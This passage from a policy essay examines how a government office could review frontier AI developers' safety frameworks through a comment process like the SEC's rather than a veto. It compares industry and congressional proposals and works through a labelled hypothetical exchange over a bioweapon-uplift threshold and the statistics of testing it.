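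ARI proposes the emergency power alongside binding standards, not as a supplement to non-binding comment. It thinks that when a developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop until they have settled the dispute, whereas under comment without a veto the developer would continue. A legislature could still adopt the emergency power without the rest of ARI's plan. The reviewer's opinion might then start the process, but keeping a model off the market for long would require the agreement of senior officials and a judge.

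### When CAISI misses its deadline

Khan's other main objection is to the deadline. Developers could release their models if CAISI missed it, so the system would constrain them least when CAISI was busiest. A developer might time its release for a busy month for CAISI.

The deadline does stop the agency from delaying a model indefinitely by never finishing its work. Khan suggests keeping the deadline but either tying CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it must do or giving it a time-limited extension. An extension would be compatible with comment without a veto if, like the short wait after a Subsidy Advice Unit report, it did not depend on what the reviewer found.

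More money would also help, but perhaps less than it seems. A House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, about fifteen times the $6.4 million estimated earlier for an office that only questioned frameworks, though CAISI would have many other duties. Khan thinks hiring experts whom developers can pay more and building computer systems that can handle classified information would be bigger constraints than computing power for tests.

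### Parts that do not exist yet

Khan objects that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models and protect whistleblowers depend on that term. The blueprint also calls for liability for severe harms without setting a standard of care, so it is unclear whether a careful developer would still be liable. It assumes there are enough qualified private auditors, when there are hardly any. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might do better to carry out the assessments itself.

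Developers could also redact their published documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the redactions were justified. Khan recommends that developers file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, and that someone be responsible for settling disputes over redactions.

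OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress could cancel the state laws immediately and then wait years for CAISI to develop its tests. California's law is already in force, so the public would lose working rules while it waited for the better ones it had been promised.

### The case for leaving out the veto

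One reason to deny the reviewer a veto is that whoever held it would have enormous power. OpenAI argues for several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper", and Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid putting one government censor between a company and its product. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how a president could let one political party have a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's because he had invested in the competitor. A reviewer that can only publish its opinion could still be biased, but it could not directly do this kind of damage.

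A reviewer without a veto is also a less attractive target for capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. A developer could use a captured licensing body to keep rivals off the market, but would gain nothing beyond more favorable letters from a captured commenting body. Capture is still a risk, though. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of self-improvement with developers, using data they supply. Khan replies that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Favorable letters from a captured reviewer could also mislead the public, which might be worse than having no letters.

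A new agency can make useful comments before it has the expertise to forbid anything. A bad question from an inexperienced reviewer wastes a few days of a developer's time, while a bad decision from an inexperienced licensing body may block a safe model for months. This seems to be the best argument for starting with comment, but OpenAI's plan makes little use of it, because developers would not have to submit models until CAISI had built up its expertise and capacity. A team reading published frameworks could start sooner, since it would not need secure computers or a new science of testing to ask how a developer had chosen a threshold.

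### The White House reviews

On 2 June, the date on OpenAI's blueprint, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It provided for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government review before release, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The review could last up to 30 days, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Developers would take part voluntarily, and the order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

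Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which the company had released days earlier. Anthropic took both offline. Officials worried that the Mythos models' ability to find software flaws might help hackers.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. It added that this should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the model had not reached the critical level for cyber risk in the company's own safety framework. The same day, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

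CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced one for that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

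#### Do the reviews work as approval?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The White House's denial may be legally accurate, but it does not settle how the reviews work in practice.

The events of June and July largely support Transformer's view. OpenAI wanted to launch publicly right away, but it delayed at the government's request and launched after government tests. It had just seen Commerce force a rival's models off the market. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded that AI companies needed "to keep the government happy", even though the order described participation as voluntary. The SEC's control over new share offerings works similarly, because most companies wait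 for the staff to finish their review even though the law lets them go ahead.

However, none of these accounts describes a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway, which would be the clearest test of whether it had a choice. The best-documented cases also date from the first weeks of the programme. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria, but how officials treated the many models released that autumn is less clear. Transformer's description therefore seems right for GPT-5.6, and plausible but not established for the reviews as a whole.

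The reviews also lack most of the features that make SEC comments tolerable. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. They finished it that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published it. The day before, ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, had written to the president asking for its release. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

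SEC staff work from published rules and eventually release their letters. A company under White House review could not show the public which standard it had met, and it would find it hard to prove any unfair treatment by officials.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes that CAISI's director report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Anthropic. CAISI itself would have no veto, but it might answer to someone who could take a model off the market, which would give developers good reason to treat its recommendations as orders. Congress could reduce this pressure by putting the reviewer in another department, or by requiring separate evidence and a court's agreement before officials restricted a model.

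#### The accord

The administration has since added voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A White House task force then gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies also have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

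Outside auditors could give officials much better information than documents alone, but a company that volunteers for an audit can usually limit what the auditor sees. ARI (2026) and other groups made this point to Senate leaders on 16 September, two weeks before the accord, when they asked for mandatory audits and safety standards set by the government.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

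Anthropic initially took the opposite position to OpenAI. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Khan describes the plan as a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Anthropic's later lobbying makes its position less clear. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

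The House bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, each large developer would have to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI, which could revoke the licence if the auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The auditor would check both compliance and adequacy, then report to CAISI. It could also refer violations to the federal Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had opted in. Breaches of the draft's transparency rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

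Under this arrangement, private verifiers would judge whether a framework is adequate, and the government would supervise the verifiers. Supporters see that as a strength. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued that competing verifiers could keep up with AI better than fixed rules. The obvious risk is that developers will hire the most lenient verifier. ARI would therefore have the government conduct all examinations at first, and always decide for itself whether a framework is adequate.

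In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's section on frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

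By early December, two other proposals were competing with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, following the outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

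| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with certified private assessors | None |
| Anthropic's June plan | A testing regime modelled on aviation | The government could block or reverse a release |
| Great American AI Act draft | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | No licensing of models; attorneys general could seek injunctions for violations |
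| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Emergency orders, subject to a court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

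The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models both before the developer used them internally and before public release, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. For over a year, the government could therefore be able to halt a model without having the routine testing needed to use that power well. A comment process needs less preparation, so it could help fill this gap.

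Comment would also be useful once licensing began. A regulator that can only approve or reject a model may approve one with a mediocre safety plan because the plan is not bad enough to justify rejection. Written questions would let the regulator press for improvements, although a developer waiting for approval would hardly feel free to decline them.

None of these bills clearly includes an exchange of questions and replies like the SEC's. Neither the official summary of the Great American AI Act draft nor Transformer's account of the three later bills mentions a duty to answer comments from CAISI. Summaries often omit procedural details, so the bills may contain a similar process. OpenAI's is the only proposal in the table that clearly calls for developers to tell the public how they responded to an official reviewer.

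## A comment process for safety frameworks, worked through

When SEC staff question a filing, they can usually cite a disclosure rule or an accounting standard. A reviewer of safety frameworks would have much less to cite, because few binding standards state what an adequate framework contains. If the reviewer says a danger threshold is too high, the developer can reasonably ask by what standard.

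One part of SEC practice avoids this problem. The SEC also concentrates on disclosure that seems "materially deficient in explanation or clarity", and a reviewer can ask a developer to explain a vague term without knowing the right answer in advance. To judge whether the explained threshold is good enough, the reviewer needs a standard, which could be the contents listed in a statute, the developer's own commitments, or criteria written by outsiders.

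### Three possible yardsticks

#### The contents a statute lists

The ten subjects that the three state laws share make a simple checklist, and a reviewer who finds one missing from a framework can cite the law. But the checklist is of little use for judging how well the framework covers each subject.

Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model. The law gives developers no test for judging adequacy. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California has to make early in carrying out the law.

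The law's definitions may be more useful to a reviewer than its list. SB 53 counts expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction as a catastrophic risk, but the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A reviewer could ask whether a developer's threshold is higher or lower than expert-level help, and what the developer compares its model with. A developer that compared its model only with rival AI models would be using a more lenient baseline than the statute's.

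Legislators could also add to the list. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have each developer name a corporate officer responsible for the framework and confirm, before releasing a model, that it has put the framework into practice. A reviewer could easily check both, but neither would show whether a threshold is safe.

#### The developer's own commitments

A developer can hardly object to a standard it wrote, and SB 53 makes developers' commitments in their safety frameworks binding. But people disagree about what those commitments mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and accused the company of leaving them out.

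*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. The general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

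A reviewer might have prevented much of this dispute by asking about the sentence a few months earlier. OpenAI would then have had to say what it meant before it knew which reading would be convenient.

But a reviewer who checks developers only against their own promises rewards those who promise little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

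#### Criteria from outside

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, supported by 21 indicators. One criterion, credibility, is close to adequacy because it concerns how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the developer follows it. Other criteria cover whether the developer is likely to comply and whether outsiders can understand and scrutinise its commitments.

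"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests that graders could use surveys, surveys combined with a workshop, or audits with confidential access. It does not grade any real frameworks. It also acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and that the rubric doesn't tell developers which commitments to make.

A study from December 2025 was much more concrete. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two more researchers then checked every score for consistency.

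Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The table's last column gives the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
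| Treating risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is based on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. The last column is more useful to a reviewer, who could show a developer that a competitor has already made the commitment in question.

The study also shows where to look for vague wording. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift" as one threshold that companies leave undefined. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

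Some commitments had become weaker. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version mentioned only "historical rates". A reviewer who checked the company only against its own commitments would have found the new version easier for it to comply with and had no reason to object.

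Using these scores as a pass mark would still be a mistake. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a developer could score well for its thresholds and still set them too high. The rankings also depend on what researchers choose to count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but far lower on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the study scored.

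The 2024 rubric comes closer to the right question, but two graders might easily answer it differently. The 65 criteria address an easier question and should produce more consistent answers. A reviewer could use the criteria to find weak passages, then use expert judgement to decide whether the substance is good enough.

#### Asking the developer to make the argument

A reviewer without a settled standard can also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer must justify its framework, not just show that it followed it. For instance, the developer could explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe to release.

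In their illustrative safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more. None of the 12 companies in the later study had stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Once a developer commits to such a figure, a reviewer can dispute both the figure and the evidence that the model meets it. Critics reply that safety cases are so hard to write and review well that they can give false assurance.

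A reviewer would probably need all of these approaches. It should say in each comment which one it is relying on, so the developer can tell a possible breach of the law from advice it may decline.

### An invented exchange

The following exchange is invented, as are the developer Larkmoor, the state review office and all the figures. Larkmoor is a large developer in a state with a law like SB 53, and the legislature has added an office that may comment on frameworks. Larkmoor has written in its framework that it will add safeguards when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to people trying to make biological weapons.

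#### 1 March 2027: Larkmoor files its framework

Larkmoor sends the office its framework on the day it adopts and publishes it. If the legislature had required a draft before adoption, changes would have been easier and less embarrassing, but developers would probably have waited for the office to finish its review, as most companies going public wait for SEC staff. That would have given the office something close to a veto.

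If Larkmoor files its framework after adopting it, the likely problem is that it will treat the text as settled and put off changes until its next annual review. The office can reduce this risk by commenting quickly and asking for important changes within weeks.

#### 22 March: the office sends three comments

> 1. Please explain how you measure "meaningful uplift": whom you test, what you compare the model with, and what result you would consider meaningful. (Basis: your duty to describe how you define and assess thresholds.)
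> 2. Please tell us which officer decides whether a model has reached this threshold, and who can overrule that officer. (Basis: your duty to describe internal governance.)
> 3. Please send us, in confidence, the results of your latest uplift test and the number of participants. Leave out the tasks and the model's answers. (Basis: our power to request information.)

Larkmoor has a legal duty to reply. It must answer questions of fact, confidentially if the facts are sensitive, but it may decline to give an opinion or follow a recommendation. This limit should make the duty easier to defend under the First Amendment. The likely failure is a polite reply that doesn't answer the question, such as a statement that Larkmoor assesses uplift "holistically". The office could then publish its question and note that Larkmoor had not answered it.

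The office asks only for summary figures because reviewers can themselves be a security risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

Larkmoor has four weeks to reply, and the office could allow one two-week extension. The most likely problem is that Larkmoor will release a new model before it replies. The office can't prevent that, but it could publish the unanswered questions on the day of the release.

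#### 16 April: Larkmoor replies

Larkmoor says it gave a written planning exercise to 40 people with biology degrees. Half used the model and half used only a search engine, and specialists judged whether each plan was workable. Larkmoor would call the uplift meaningful if the model "substantially" increased the share of workable plans. The chief executive decides, and only the board can overrule that decision.

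Larkmoor reports confidentially that six of the 20 people with the model produced a workable plan, compared with three of the 20 with the search engine. It concludes that the model gave no meaningful uplift.

The success rate rose from 15% to 30%, but the test was too small to support Larkmoor's conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +40 percentage points, so the model may have helped a lot or not at all. The office could not have found this problem in the published framework.

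#### 30 April: the office makes a recommendation

The office recommends that Larkmoor add safeguards unless a test rules out an increase of 10 percentage points. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. The office cites no rule for the figure and tells Larkmoor that it may decline the recommendation.

The choice of figure makes a large difference to the cost of the test. Suppose that the model really gives no help, so the success rate is *p* in both groups. For an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of *d*, using a 95% confidence interval, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

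n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

If *p* is 15%, Larkmoor would need about 200 people in each group to rule out a 10-point increase, but only 50 to rule out a 20-point one.

On 5 May Larkmoor appeals to a panel of three outside specialists, who may withdraw or reword a comment. A company under SEC review can take a disagreement only to other SEC officials. On 11 May the panel lets the recommendation stand and tells the office to acknowledge the cost of the larger test. A developer with many lawyers is likely to appeal every comment to wear the reviewers down, so the law allows one appeal per review. It may also be hard to find specialists with no ties to the industry.

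#### 14 May: Larkmoor accepts part of the recommendation

Larkmoor agrees to add safeguards unless a test rules out an increase of a stated size, but it sets that size at 20 points. It says recruiting 400 qualified people would take most of a year, while it could start a test with 100 in June. It amends its framework the same day and publishes its reasons.

Because Larkmoor's first test could not rule out a 20-point increase, the new rule requires the company to add safeguards to its current model until a larger test shows they are unnecessary. A less cooperative developer would have applied the rule only to future models, and the office would have had to notice that the current one was left out.

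#### 21 May: the office closes the review

The office still thinks 20 points is too high, but it stops writing, as it normally does after two rounds, and records what remains in dispute. Audit Analytics' *What happens when a company doesn't return or fully comply* describes a much longer SEC exchange, which ran to 17 letters over roughly 358 days and ended with the staff still concerned and no closing letter. Larkmoor's review has taken 60 days from first letter to last, close to the 54-day average Deloitte found for SEC reviews in 2023.

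Larkmoor must list the unresolved comment in its framework and in the report it publishes with each new model, and may add its own position. The likely failure is a long list of minor disagreements that nobody reads. The office should therefore list only comments that could affect whether a developer adds a safeguard or releases a model.

The office does not refer Larkmoor to the Attorney General, because declining a recommendation is legal. It would refer the company if Larkmoor had withheld facts, given false figures or broken its amended framework. If the confidential results had suggested an imminent catastrophe, the office would have gone to whichever officials had emergency power to stop a release.

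Referral to the Attorney General could fail if the office mentions it so readily that developers treat advice as an order, or if the Attorney General never acts and developers stop worrying about it. Nolan reports that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the Attorney General is acting. The office could publish the number of referrals each year and their outcomes.

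Anthropic has proposed giving developers 30 days to correct a violation. That grace period would be more appropriate for a missing paragraph in a framework than for a dangerous model already on the market.

### A closing letter that is hard to mistake for approval

Larkmoor would naturally like to tell customers that the state has reviewed its safety plan. The office could make its closing letter less useful for this purpose by writing something like:

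> We have finished reviewing the framework that Larkmoor adopted on 1 March 2027 and amended on 14 May. We recommended a stricter threshold for biological weapons, and Larkmoor declined. We did not test any model or inspect Larkmoor's security. This letter does not approve the framework or mean that any model is safe. It lapses when Larkmoor materially changes the framework, and no later than 21 May 2028.

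A disclaimer alone probably wouldn't be enough, since banks rely on finished SEC reviews and food manufacturers rely on the FDA's "no questions" letters, even though neither is an approval.

It would help if the office sent every developer a closing letter, however poor its framework. Customers would then learn nothing from Larkmoor having one, and would have to look at the unresolved comments. The office should also avoid overall grades, which are easy to advertise. If Larkmoor claimed that the state had approved its framework, it might break the ban on materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

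### Checking the answers against practice

The exchange has produced a clearer promise, but the office still needs to know whether Larkmoor keeps it. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning a framework into a list of controls that a reviewer can check one by one. For Larkmoor's new rule, the reviewer would check that:

- each group in the test had at least 50 people
- the result ruled out a 20-point increase, or Larkmoor added the safeguards
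- the chief executive recorded the decision before the release

Some of the evidence will already be public. By the time a large developer in California releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A reviewer could compare these summaries with the framework on the day they appear.

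The Midas Project made this kind of comparison in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a framework in which it said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

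Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, an official reviewer could have asked about the missing tiers after the June preview and before the company released the other two models.

Public documents show only what a developer chooses to report. Homewood and colleagues list stronger sources, including internal reports, staff interviews, and technical evidence such as monitoring systems and code. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, though they may also censor themselves. A small office couldn't investigate every promise this way, but it could choose a few at random each year, without telling developers which ones, and leave the rest to auditors like those Illinois will require.

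A developer may pass every check and still run a poor test. Larkmoor could recruit 50 people for each group but give them too little time to learn how to use the model, which would make the model seem less helpful than it is. To detect such flaws, the office could have an independent laboratory repeat one test a year with its own participants, then use the next letter to ask about any difference in the results.
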